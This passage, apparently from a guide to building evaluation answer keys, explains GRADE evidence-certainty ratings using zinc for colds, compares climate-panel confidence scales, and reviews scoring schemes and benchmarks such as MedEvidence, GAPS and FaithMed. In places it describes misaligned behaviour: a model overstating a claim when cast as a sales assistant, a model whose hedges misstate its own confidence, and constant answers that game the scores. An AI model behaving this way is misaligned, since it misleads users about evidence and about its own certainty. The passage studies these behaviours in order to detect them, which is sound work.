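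Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. The rating drops one level if the confidence interval crosses the threshold, and usually two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. For example, lower doses of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, led to an estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 than standard doses, but the interval ran from 60 fewer deaths to 36 more. Guyatt and colleagues would lower this rating by two levels. As an informal check, they suggest that two levels is right if "may reduce deaths" seems a fairer summary than "likely reduces deaths".

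A narrow interval can mislead when the effect is very large and the trials are small, because later trials often don't confirm such early results. In that case, the rater checks whether the trials together have as many participants as one properly planned trial would need. For outcomes measured on a scale, such as days of illness, a rule of thumb is 800 participants in total.

Publication bias arises when studies with disappointing results are never published. One investigation compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with what journals had published. The agency considered 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A reader of the journals would have seen 48 apparent successes and three failures. Reviewers seldom have a list of registered trials to compare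 against, so they look for indirect signs, such as small studies that nearly all favor the treatment, or a set of small trials funded by companies.

These deductions require judgment. In its answers to users' questions, Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* explains that two concerns, each too small to lower a rating alone, can together justify lowering it by one level.

### Reasons to raise the level

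Raters raise the level mainly for observational studies, and only for those without further problems. Guyatt and colleagues suggest considering one level up if the treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves the risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. Hidden differences between the groups are unlikely to explain such a large effect, so the rating would rise from low to moderate.

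A dose-response pattern, in which more of the treatment comes with more of the effect, can also raise the certainty rating. But a second factor can produce the same pattern. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the cause turned out to be smoking, since heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* includes a third reason from the wider GRADE rules, which applies when any remaining bias would have hidden the effect. For example, if doctors gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than the rest, the drug probably works at least as well as it appears to. Core GRADE leaves this reason out and keeps the other two.

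### Working through the zinc rating

The 2024 Cochrane review rated each outcome separately. These are five of its results:

| Outcome | Pooled result (95% interval) | *I*² | Studies (people) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a cold treated with zinc | 2.37 days shorter (0.53 to 4.21) | 97% | 8 (972) | Low |
| Still ill at the end of follow-up, treated with zinc | Risk ratio 0.52 (0.21 to 1.27) | 65% | 5 (357) | Very low |
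| Minor side effects of treatment | Risk ratio 1.34 (1.15 to 1.55) | 44% | 16 (2,084) | Moderate |
| Catching a cold while taking zinc | Risk ratio 0.93 (0.85 to 1.01) | 20% | 9 (1,449) | Low |
| Length of colds caught while taking zinc | 0.63 days shorter (1.29 shorter to 0.04 longer) | 77% | 3 (740) | Moderate |

All of the evidence came from randomized trials, so each outcome started at high certainty. The first outcome lost two levels. For the review as a whole, Cochrane reports unclear descriptions of how people were assigned to groups and varied ways of giving zinc. The first problem counts as risk of bias, and the second probably contributed to the inconsistency (*I*² = 97%).

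The older review of lozenges alone, *Zinc Supplementation Reduces Common Cold Duration among Healthy Adults*, explains why it rated the certainty of the evidence for this outcome as low. The rating started at high, then dropped one level for serious inconsistency and another for serious risk of bias.

The other three reasons to lower the rating apply less clearly to Cochrane's result on how long treated colds last. Indirectness isn't a large concern, since the trials tested zinc in people with colds and measured how long they were ill. Imprecision needn't lower the rating if the threshold is no effect, because the confidence interval excludes zero and the trials have more than 800 participants. Publication bias is harder to dismiss, because most of the review's 34 studies either were funded by organizations with commercial ties or didn't report their funding. The eight trials behind this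 result are also too few for the usual statistical tests, which need at least ten.

Suppose a test asks whether zinc shortens colds by an important amount, and patients consider one day important. Cochrane's interval includes benefits of less than a day, so under the 2025 rules the rating would drop another level, to very low. The older review's interval for lozenges, 1.12 to 3.39 days, is entirely above one day, so that rating would remain low. A builder who correctly copied Cochrane's "low" into a question about an important benefit would still overstate the certainty of the evidence.

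The same reasoning applies to the other rows. The interval for still being ill runs from a large benefit to a possible harm, which alone could lower the rating by two levels. For minor side effects, the whole interval is far from 1 and the trial results are more consistent, so the rating is only one level below high.

Hemilä and Chalker dispute the result for treatment. They object that the pooled analysis mixed lozenges with nasal zinc, combined daily doses ranging from 0.046 mg to 190 mg, left out the trial by Mossad and colleagues, and included a trial in children. They prefer to measure the effect as a percentage, since zinc can't shorten a one-day cold by 2.37 days. Their own pooled analysis of lozenges in adults found colds 37% shorter, with an interval from 27% to 46%.

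The two analyses disagree less about the size of the effect than this suggests. According to Cochrane's *Inconclusive evidence suggests zinc may slightly shorten common cold*, colds in the placebo groups lasted about a week on average, so 2.37 days is roughly a third of that. They disagree mainly about certainty. Hemilä and Chalker call the evidence "very strong" and cite a *P* value of one in a billion. A *P* value that small rules out chance but not bias, because flawed trials can produce one as easily as sound trials can.

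They also argue that the trials disagree because the lozenges differed in dose and ingredients. Some contained citric acid or other substances that bind zinc and keep it from acting in the throat. If this explanation is right, the rater should split the evidence and needn't lower the rating for inconsistency. It makes biological sense but relies on comparing different trials, which is weaker evidence under Core GRADE than a comparison within trials. Hemilä's own Finnish trial also found no benefit from about 78 mg of zinc a day, given as zinc acetate, even though that dose is above the 75 mg he and Chalker associate with a benefit. Their case for rating lozenges separately is good, but "very strong" seems too high.

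### How to read a level

A GRADE level describes how far the studies justify confidence in a claim. GRADE attaches no percentages to its levels, so "low" doesn't mean that a claim has a 30% chance of being true, for example. A probability can also draw on other knowledge, such as what zinc does to viruses in a laboratory dish. Someone could therefore reasonably think it 75% likely that zinc lozenges shorten colds and still agree that the evidence is of low certainty. A builder who wants to score stated probabilities will need a source of probabilities other than GRADE.

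Low certainty that a treatment works is also different from evidence that it doesn't. Reviewers can be highly certain that a treatment has little or no effect. For example, a 2020 Cochrane review of the omega-3 fats found in fish oil pooled 45 trials with about 144,000 people. It found little or no effect on deaths from any cause (risk ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.01), and the reviewers rated the certainty as high. About 79 in every 1,000 participants died, so the interval amounts to roughly 6 fewer deaths to 1 more per 1,000. If only a difference of at least 10 deaths per 1,000 matters, the trials rule out an important effect in either direction. With a threshold of 5, the interval would just cross it, and the rating would drop to moderate under the current rules.

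In a test, an answer that omega-3 supplements "may" reduce deaths is wrong, and an answer that "the evidence is unclear" understates how certain the evidence is. A judge that marks every cautious answer about supplements as good would miss both errors.

The level of certainty is also separate from the strength of a recommendation. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) treats moving from evidence to recommendations as a separate step. Two people can accept the same certainty rating for zinc and still decide differently about taking it.

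### The climate panel's scale

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judges the evidence for each finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It combines the two into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence.

Agreement partly corresponds to GRADE's check for inconsistency, but it also covers whether different kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. Climate scientists can't run randomized trials on planets, for example, but they can compare temperature records, physical theory and computer models. Agreement between these strengthens a conclusion because they are unlikely to share the same flaw. GRADE has no direct way to raise a certainty rating for this kind of agreement.

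The panel also has a separate probability scale, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The two scales can appear in one passage. In the 2021 report, for example, the panel calls it virtually certain (at least 99%) that hot extremes have become more frequent and intense over most land areas since the 1950s, and has high confidence that human-caused climate change is the main driver. An answer key that draws on these reports needs a field for each scale.

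The panel has no fixed starting level or list of deductions, so its ratings are harder for an outsider to retrace than GRADE's. The authors are supposed to explain their reasoning in the chapters, so a builder who wants to know why a finding got "medium" has to look there.

### Calculating a probability from conflicting texts

A builder might hope to have software weigh the sources instead. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does something similar. It splits a model's answer into short claims, finds relevant passages, and uses a language model to decide whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim. It then calculates the probability that each claim is true.

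Each claim starts at 0.5, and each passage has a prior probability of 0.99 of being true. In one example, a first passage supports a claim with strength 0.8 and a second contradicts it with strength 0.9. If the claim is true, the passages contribute a weight of

0.8 × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.0864.

If it is false, they contribute

(0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × 0.9 = 0.1854.

The probability of the claim is 0.0864 ÷ (0.0864 + 0.1854), or 0.32. When a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 0.59 because the second passage is now less credible. This improves on many earlier checkers, which assume that the passages don't conflict. In tests on biographies, history questions and other general topics, the system found more of the supported claims than competing systems.

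The formula isn't a substitute for rating evidence, as the zinc trials show. In his article, Nathan Seppa counted five studies that had found a benefit and five that hadn't. If we treat each study as one passage with a strength of 0.9 and leave out any links between passages, the ten cancel out and the probability that zinc works is 0.5. Adding the new trial of 48 people that Seppa reported raises it to 0.89. A trial of 5,000 people would have had the same effect, because with these settings the formula counts passages and ignores the size and quality of the studies behind them.

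Marinescu and colleagues allow a lower prior for a less reliable source. If the small trial's prior is 0.6, the probability rises only to 0.68. But someone has to choose that 0.6, and choosing it sensibly takes the same information about bias and precision that a GRADE rater collects. The system seems more useful for finding conflicts that a person should examine.

### Questions that are not about treatments

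GRADE was developed for questions about treatments, and several of its parts need to be reworked for other questions. The most important is the starting level, because randomized trials are not always the best design, or even possible. For a question about how well a test or screening tool works, the ideal study gives the tool to a group of people and checks the results against a reliable standard, without randomizing anyone. *Identifying children exposed to maltreatment*, a review of ways to recognize abused children, therefore starts such studies at high certainty and applies the usual five reasons for lowering the rating.

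The usual starting ratings can often be kept for questions about causes. Nobody will randomize people to smoke for 30 years, so the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer is observational and starts at low. But smoking raises the risk far more than fivefold, and heavier smoking raises it further, which is enough to bring the rating up to high. The rules work less well for an exposure that does modest harm, such as one that raises a risk by 20%. Evidence from good observational studies could then stay at low indefinitely, even if many of them agree.

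A question such as "How many colds does an adult catch in a year?" involves no treatment or comparison, so "no effect" is meaningless as a threshold. A builder could start surveys of random samples at a high rating and surveys of volunteers at a lower one. The builder would also have to decide how precise the answer must be, for example to within one cold a year, and lower the rating if the interval is wider. The five reasons for lowering a rating still apply with small changes. For instance, a survey that relies on memory has a risk of bias, and a survey from a single city is indirect evidence about a country.

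The standard wording needs to change too, since "may have a benefit" doesn't describe a count. The builder should write down the new starting levels, thresholds and phrases before rating anything, and should not call the result a GRADE rating unless it follows published GRADE guidance for that type of question. Otherwise, users will assume "moderate" means the same for a survey of colds as for a trial of zinc.

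## Writing the key and scoring the answers

Besides the certainty rating, the builder of an answer key has to store the rest of the finding, decide which words in a model's answer correspond to each certainty level, and choose a formula for the score.

### What to store for each question

Many systematic reviews already include a table with most of what a builder needs. HIFA's *BMJ* (2025), a post on a health-information forum, quotes the sixth Core GRADE paper on these "summary of findings" tables. They give the relative effect, the absolute effect and the certainty of the evidence for each outcome. An answer key also needs the direction, the threshold, a date and a source. Here are three example records, all from Cochrane reviews:

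| Field | Zinc and the length of a cold | Zinc and still being ill | Omega-3 and deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does zinc shorten a cold, compared with a placebo? | Does zinc make people less likely to be ill at the end of follow-up? | Do omega-3 fats reduce deaths from any cause? |
| Direction | Shorter | Not known | Little or no difference |
| Size (95% interval) | 2.37 days (0.53 to 4.21) | Risk ratio 0.52 (0.21 to 1.27) | Risk ratio 0.97 (0.93 to 1.01), or about 6 fewer to 1 more deaths per 1,000 |
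| Threshold | No effect | No effect | 10 deaths per 1,000 |
| Certainty | Low | Very low | High |
| Source | Cochrane, 2024 | Cochrane, 2024 | Cochrane, 2020 |

The full record should also include the date of the reviewers' last search and their reasons for lowering the rating, so that anyone who disputes the rating can see what it was based on.

The size field needs absolute numbers because relative ones can mislead. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a treatment that cuts hip fractures by 16%. If 20 in every 1,000 people would otherwise break a hip in a year, the treatment prevents about 3 fractures per 1,000, which most people would call a small effect. If 200 would, it prevents 32, which many would call moderate or large. An answer that calls the effect "large" could therefore be right for some patients and wrong for others.

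### Keeping "no effect" apart from "not known"

A key that allows only "yes" and "no" would probably store "no" for both the second and third records. But only the omega-3 trials rule out an important effect, so "nobody knows" is a good answer to the second question but a bad one to the third.

When a confidence interval includes zero, builders can easily mistake "not known" for "no effect". Santesso and colleagues take the size of the effect from the best estimate and lower the certainty when the interval is wide. In their hypothetical example, a treatment is estimated to improve quality of life by 1.5 points on a 10-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Patients consider 1 point important and the evidence is of low certainty, so the finding is "may increase quality of life". If the best estimate were only 0.3 points, the finding would be "may have little to no effect".

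In an answer, "no evidence of an effect" can mean that good trials found no effect or that nobody has run any. The marking instructions should specify how the judge is to treat the phrase, for example as "not known" unless the answer also states that trials found no difference.

### GRADE's standard wording

GRADE has a template for stating a finding in one sentence. Santesso and colleagues developed it through workshops with about 80 people and a survey of 110 people who produce or use systematic reviews. Nearly all of those who answered the question (84 of 85) agreed that a statement should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. This is a shortened version for a treatment X that reduces some outcome:

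| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction | X reduces it | X reduces it slightly | X results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction | X probably reduces it | X probably reduces it slightly | X probably results in little to no difference |
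| Low | X may result in a large reduction | X may reduce it | X may reduce it slightly | X may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

"Likely" can replace "probably", and "the evidence suggests" can replace "may". At the very low level, authors can mention a direction or leave it out.

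The words for low certainty are the least settled. Survey respondents complained that "may" could mean "may not". When the survey offered alternatives, 52% rejected "likely", 50% rejected "appears" and 57% rejected "suggests". The team had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% found unacceptable. It dropped "appears" but kept "suggests", which some respondents had said could work better. A judge should therefore be fairly tolerant about wording when certainty is low.

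Certainty is also a continuum, and some ratings fall close to a border between levels. Santesso and colleagues let authors choose wording from either side in such cases. A builder can likewise record that a rating is borderline and give full marks for either level.

### Turning an answer's words into a level

Authors use this table to choose words for a level, but a judge has to go from words to a level. That is harder, because a model that writes "may" is not necessarily following GRADE. The marking instructions could have the judge work through these steps:

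1. Find the part of the answer that addresses the stored question, and note the direction it gives.
2. Look for a direct comment on the evidence, such as "the trials are small and disagree". If there is one, use it to set the level.
3. If there isn't, use the verb or adverb and the wording table.
4. Set aside hedges about the speaker's own knowledge, such as "I'm not sure, but", and score them separately.

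By these steps, "Zinc shortens colds, though the trials are small and disagree" counts as low certainty despite its plain verb.

A builder could instead ask the judge to turn each hedge into a probability. Researchers have studied how people do this for more than half a century. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several of these studies and gives average values of 85% for "very likely", 59% for "somewhat likely" and 21% for "not likely". But people disagree a lot about what such words mean. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

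The order of the phrases is more dependable than the exact numbers. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people put numbers on 14 expressions in sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". The researchers chose statements that readers could not check, so that only the expression could affect the number. On average, the numbers rose steadily as the expressions became more confident. This supports sorting answers into a few ordered levels.

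Context also changes how people read a hedge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* describes studies in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common, or when its consequences were severe. A reader might therefore think "may cause liver damage" means a higher probability than "may cause a headache", even if the evidence for both is equally weak.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports earlier work in which models interpreted these phrases much as people do, except that the models' own beliefs about the statement distorted their interpretations far more than people's did. A model judge with a prior belief that zinc works might therefore read "may shorten a cold" as a stronger claim than a skeptical judge would. The builder can test for this by attaching the same hedge to famous and invented treatments and checking whether the judge assigns the same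 level.

GRADE levels aren't probabilities, so even a perfect conversion would give the wrong kind of number. The same paper lists five phrases that people understand consistently enough for a standard scale ("very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely"), and GRADE's "may" is not among them.

The builder can avoid most of these difficulties by asking models to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. But the test then measures what models report when prompted, not whether they mention weak evidence on their own. Running the test with and without this request would show how often a model can identify weak evidence but doesn't mention the weakness in an ordinary answer.

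### An illustrative scoring scheme

The following scheme is only an illustration, but it is simple enough to work out by hand:

mark = *D* × (1 − *d*/3)

*D* is 1 if the answer gives the right direction and 0 if it gives the wrong one. *d* is the number of levels between the certainty the answer expresses and the certainty in the key. There are four levels, so *d* is at most 3.

If the key's level is very low, *D* is always 1, because there is no established direction to get right. At any other level, *D* is 0 if the answer gives no direction.

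The table shows the marks for four answers about zinc. The first two keys each come from a single trial and use right-or-wrong marking, and a reply the judge classes as not attempted scores 0. The weighed key is "shorter, low certainty". Both the Cochrane review and the older review, which covers only lozenges, support that rating, so the marks would be the same for a question about lozenges.

| Answer | Key from the American trial ("yes") | Key from the Finnish trial ("no") | Weighed key |
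|---|---|---|---|
| "Zinc shortens colds." | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "Zinc may shorten colds, but the evidence is weak." | 1 or 0, depending on the judge | 0 | 1 |
| "Zinc doesn't shorten colds." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Nobody knows whether zinc shortens colds." | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either single-trial key gives full marks to one of the firm answers, and the careful answer can at best tie with it. The careful answer scores highest under the weighed key. The firm "yes" gets partial credit because its direction is right but it overstates the certainty by two levels.

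The zero for "nobody knows" discourages a model from giving that answer to every question to avoid a wrong direction, though it may seem harsh here because the answer is only one level too cautious. If a missing direction didn't count against an answer, this one would earn 0.67, and a model that always said "nobody knows" would average 0.50 on a test with equal numbers of questions at each level. Half credit for a missing direction is a reasonable compromise, which would give this answer 0.33 and that model an average of 0.38.

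The scheme also doesn't score the size of the effect, so "zinc may shorten a cold by two weeks" would earn full marks. A builder could separately check whether any number in the answer falls within the stored interval.

### Why constant answers score too well

More seriously, the scheme gives substantial credit to models that don't distinguish strong evidence from weak. Suppose the key's levels are evenly spread and a model always gets the direction right but rates all evidence "low". It earns 0.67, 1, 0.67 and 0.33 on questions at the very low, low, moderate and high levels, for an average of 0.67. A model that also gets every direction right but rates all evidence "high" earns 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, for an average of 0.50.

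An uneven spread of questions across the levels can make this worse. If 30% of the questions are at the very low level, 40% low, 20% moderate and 10% high, the model that always answers "low" averages 0.77. Someone who didn't know how the test worked could mistake that for a respectable score.

This happens because marks fall in proportion to the distance from the correct level. If a model can't tell how strong the evidence is, it does best by choosing a middle level, where it is at most two levels off. A builder can address this by reporting three more things.

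The first is the score that each possible answer would earn if it were given for every question on the same test. These baselines take a minute to calculate, and they show readers that 0.70 is a poor result on a test where always answering "low" earns 0.67.

The second is weighted kappa, a version of the kappa statistic that takes into account how far apart two ratings are. With marks that fall in proportion to distance, it is

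weighted kappa = 1 − (average distance between answers and key) ÷ (average distance if the answers were shuffled among the questions).

If a model gives the same answer to every question, shuffling its answers changes nothing, so the two averages are equal and the model always scores 0. A model that matches the key perfectly scores 1.

The third is how often the model over-claims and how often it under-claims. The table compares five imaginary models that always get the direction right, on a test with evenly spread levels.

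| Model | Average mark | Weighted kappa | Over-claims | Under-claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "high" | 0.50 | 0 | 75% | 0% |
| Always says "low" | 0.67 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Picks a level at random | 0.58 | 0 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| One level too firm where possible | 0.75 | 0.40 | 75% | 0% |
| One level too cautious where possible | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0% | 75% |

The model that always says "low" has an average mark close behind those of the last two models, although they respond to the evidence and it doesn't. Kappa clearly separates it from them. But kappa doesn't distinguish between the last two, even though the firm one might lead people to take treatments that don't work and the cautious one might put them off treatments that do.

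Weighted kappa depends on the mix of levels, so builders shouldn't compare kappas from tests with very different mixes. It is of no use if nearly all questions are at one level. By convention, it also treats the step from "low" to "moderate" as equal to the step from "moderate" to "high". Because it covers only the level, builders should also report the share of answers with the right direction.

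### Scoring honesty separately

An answer can hedge as much as the evidence warrants and still misrepresent the model's own confidence. Suppose a model gives contradictory answers about zinc when asked repeatedly, and one of them is "there is definitely low-certainty evidence that zinc shortens colds". That answer earns full marks against the weighed key, even though "definitely" expresses more confidence than the model has.

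Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a measure for this. It compares two numbers for each claim in a reply:

- Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, going only by how the reply words it.
- Confidence is the share of 20 new answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim.

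The score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence. If a model states flatly that someone was born in 1961 but contradicts this in 8 of 20 new answers, its decisiveness is about 1, its confidence is 0.6, and its score is about 0.6. The model could raise its score by writing "I think it was 1961".

Constant answers were a problem here too. A model that is always decisive gets a score equal to its average confidence, which may be high. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands of confidence and weight each band equally, so that a model that is always decisive scores about 0.5. With ordinary prompts, the five models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking the models to hedge when unsure raised some of the scores, to 0.70 at best. These models are old, but the measure is still in use.

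The score from Yona and colleagues needs a change before it can work with weighed evidence. Suppose a model writes in all 20 new answers that zinc may shorten colds but the evidence is weak. If the judge takes the claim to be "zinc shortens colds", the decisiveness might be 0.5 and the confidence 1, so a perfect answer scores only 0.5. If the claim is "there is weak evidence that zinc shortens colds", both numbers are close to 1, and so is the score. The judge should therefore treat hedges about the evidence as part of the claim, and lower the decisiveness only for hedges about the model's own knowledge. Yona and colleagues didn't face this problem because they used questions with a single correct answer.

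Training methods can also confuse the two kinds of hedge. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches hedge phrases to a model's confidence, using a meta-analysis of how people interpret those phrases. This makes sense for facts like birthdays, but if a model consistently answered that zinc shortens colds, such a method would have it state the claim firmly, however weak the trials were.

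A model that uses "perhaps" differently from people could still be honest if it always used the word for the same level of confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given phrase, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the phrase on other questions. The average error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, on new questions from the same dataset. It was larger for every model on other datasets, at 0.12 to 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

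The phrases seemed to keep roughly the same order across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A builder therefore has to work out what a model's "perhaps" means in medicine from repeated answers to the medical questions, not to trivia questions.

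Repeated answers can't show whether a model answers differently when it has a reason to. To test that, a builder could adapt the method of the 2025 MASK benchmark. The builder would ask the question neutrally and record the level the model expresses, then ask again with the model in the role of a lozenge company's sales assistant. A shift from "may shorten colds" to "shortens colds" is an overstatement of two levels. A test only for contradictions might miss it, because both answers point in the same direction.

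A third comparison is of a model's hedges with the correctness of its answers, which is what "calibrated" usually refers to. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 80 models on a difficult multiple-choice exam. A separate model read the hedges in each reply and turned them into an uncertainty score. These scores matched the models' accuracy better than the percentages the models stated or the probabilities they assigned to their own words. So hedges can give useful information about errors, even though Yona and colleagues found that hedges matched the models' own confidence poorly.

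Tao and colleagues also found that small models often ignored the instructions, and that the model judge tended to score those replies as highly uncertain. Many of those replies were wrong, so the small models misleadingly appeared to be good at signaling their errors. Replies that don't follow the required format should have their own category.

### Three designs in use

*GAPS*, FaithMed and AskTrip all draw on medicine's methods for weighing evidence. *GAPS* is a test, FaithMed is a way to train models, and AskTrip is a service that answers clinicians' questions.

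*GAPS* uses GRADE to write its marking criteria. Its published sample has 92 questions about lung cancer and 1,691 criteria. An automated agent turns each question into the four-part form that Core GRADE uses. It then searches a US guideline and the papers behind it, notes the certainty of what it finds, and writes the criteria. Some earn credit, in three tiers from "must have" to "nice to have", and others carry penalties for errors. The score is

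(credit earned − penalties) ÷ maximum credit,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Any critical error, such as recommending a dangerous drug, makes it 0. Three model judges vote on each criterion, and their verdicts agreed with those of five senior clinicians 90% of the time (kappa 0.77).

The certainty of the evidence affects what the agent writes, but the scoring formula doesn't include it. A reply gets credit for calling evidence weak only if one of the criteria covers that. The agent searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then trials. The paper calls this order the GRADE hierarchy, but GRADE rates bodies of evidence and doesn't rank guidelines above reviews. Another rule deducts a little for text that matches none of the credit-earning criteria, so a true and useful addition can lose marks, as it can when a judge checks only whether an answer is faithful to the reference.

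Models did worst on the test's questions where evidence is sparse or conflicting. GPT-5 averaged 0.45 on these, compared with 0.72 on factual questions, and the other four models scored below 0.35 on them. The test has only seven such questions, so the exact figures are unreliable.

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model during training for following the steps of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the result. A model judge checks each step of the reasoning against a list of criteria. For appraisal, it checks whether the model reports its sources accurately, points out conflicts between them, and flags when they don't answer the question.

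Test writers could also trim their criteria the way Zhang and colleagues did. They scored 300 sample answers, then removed criteria that nearly all answers met or nearly all failed, merged those that gave almost the same results, and rewrote those that seldom applied. This reduced 26 criteria to 15, which a medical expert then reviewed.

FaithMed improved accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points over training that rewarded only correct final answers. In the smaller of the two models, the appraisal score rose from 23.5 to 44.9 out of 100. Rewarding each step also worked better than giving one reward for the whole reasoning chain. But the accuracy gains came from exam-style questions with settled answers, so they don't show that the models learned to describe weak evidence well.

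The "uncertainty calibration" criterion could train models to hedge too much. A model passes if it includes at least one hedge when the evidence is weak. The criterion doesn't penalize hedging when the evidence is strong (under-claiming, in the scheme above), so a model that always hedges would always pass. A builder who borrows this criterion should add one that fails an answer for hedging when the evidence is strong.

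AskTrip, a tool from the medical research search engine Trip Database, rates each answer as it produces it, without a stored answer key. It gives two scores from 1 to 3. Evidence strength depends on the type of study, consistency and directness. Answer quality depends on whether the answer addresses the question, reflects the evidence faithfully and draws suitably cautious conclusions. When asked whether 10% salicylic acid in soft paraffin is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly, AskTrip found almost no direct evidence but explained the difference and said that nobody had compared them. The answer scored 1 for evidence strength and 3 for answer quality.

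Trip Database's *Understanding the strength of evidence in our clinical QA system* (2025) describes an earlier score based on the types of source behind an answer. A poor answer could score high if it cited good reviews. In 2026 the company added a rating for answer quality but combined the two scores into one colored label.

In *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score* (2026), the company's blogger, jrbtrip, describes a clinician who asked AskTrip about radiation therapy for osteoarthritis. AskTrip replied that the evidence was limited and indirect, next to a green box that said "Good". The clinician and a medical student at first thought the label meant that AskTrip favored the treatment, but it described confidence in the cautious answer. In September, Trip Database announced in *User feedback on the AskTrip Answer Score an update* (2026) that it had removed the colored overall score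 and now showed the two ratings separately.

Test builders make a mistake if they publish only an overall average, because a model that describes strong evidence accurately and weak evidence badly might get the same average as one with the opposite problem. A weighed key already records the strength of the evidence for each question, so they can report results separately for each level of strength.

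## What tests built on weighed evidence have found

Researchers have tested models against systematic reviews, guidelines and graded claims. Models generally did well when the evidence was strong and consistent, and worst when the correct answer was that nobody knows. But these tests have faults, and some of their best-known results are weaker evidence about models than they appear.

### Two early tests

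In *ClimateX* (2023), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth took about 8,000 statements from the climate panel's reports and asked models how much confidence the panel had placed in each one. The best model was right 47% of the time, and the models consistently overstated the panel's confidence in statements it had rated low or medium. A test that labelled every statement as true would not have detected this overconfidence.

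ConflictingQA, which Wan, Wallace and Klein published in 2024, has 238 controversial questions with online sources that argue for and against each claim. According to Wang and Chen's summary, models often favored superficially relevant sources over deeper reasoning. The questions had no definitive answers, so the test could measure what swayed a model but not whether it should have been swayed. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

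### Reaching Cochrane's verdict from the same studies

MedEvidence tests whether a model can reach a Cochrane review's conclusion from the underlying studies, without seeing the review. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes its 284 questions, which come from 100 reviews. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model chooses from five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect (the reviewers analyzed the data but couldn't reach a conclusion) and insufficient data (there was too little to analyze).

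Three annotators wrote the questions by hand. They kept a question only if studies with usable numbers carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis, so a model that reads and weighs the studies well has most of the evidence it needs to answer.

DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models, with 62.4% correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Both figures have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the gap between them could be due to chance. All 24 models got the same 53 questions wrong. Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose and often confused with "no difference". Training on medical text usually made models worse, and models designed to reason at length did no better overall.

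Accuracy also rose with the certainty of the evidence. An answer key that relies on a single source for each answer doesn't record how certain the evidence is, so its users couldn't have seen this pattern.

In MedEvidence's answer key, however, the annotators stored both "X reduces Y" and "X may reduce Y" as "lower". Cochrane's finding that zinc may shorten colds would also become "lower", and a model that treated the evidence as strong would get full marks. The test can therefore catch a model that reports an effect where the reviewers reported only uncertainty, but not one that treats low-certainty evidence as high-certainty. The annotators also discarded findings for which the reviewers gave a direction but said they were very uncertain.

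The marking was also strict about format. DeepSeek V3 correctly answered that cleaning newborns' umbilical cords with an antiseptic reduces deaths, but lost the mark because it put its answer in bold. Formatting errors don't explain the low scores, since on average only 58.1% of the correctly formatted answers were right.

### Do models count studies or weigh them?

For each question, Polzak and colleagues calculated the share of studies that individually lead to the review's answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review and 41.21% of the time when none did. They take this as a sign that models struggle to judge the quality of evidence and to stay skeptical of weak results.

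A model that only counted studies would show a gap like this. Suppose four equally large trials each find a reduction of 1.2 standard errors. None is significant at the usual threshold of 1.96, so the model would count all four as "no difference". Pooling the trials halves the standard error, so the combined reduction is 2.4 standard errors and a reviewer would conclude "lower".

One question in MedEvidence is whether antibiotics before breast cancer surgery prevent infections. Some of the seven studies found a significant reduction and others didn't, and the review concluded that infections were less common with antibiotics. Only two of the 24 models gave that answer.

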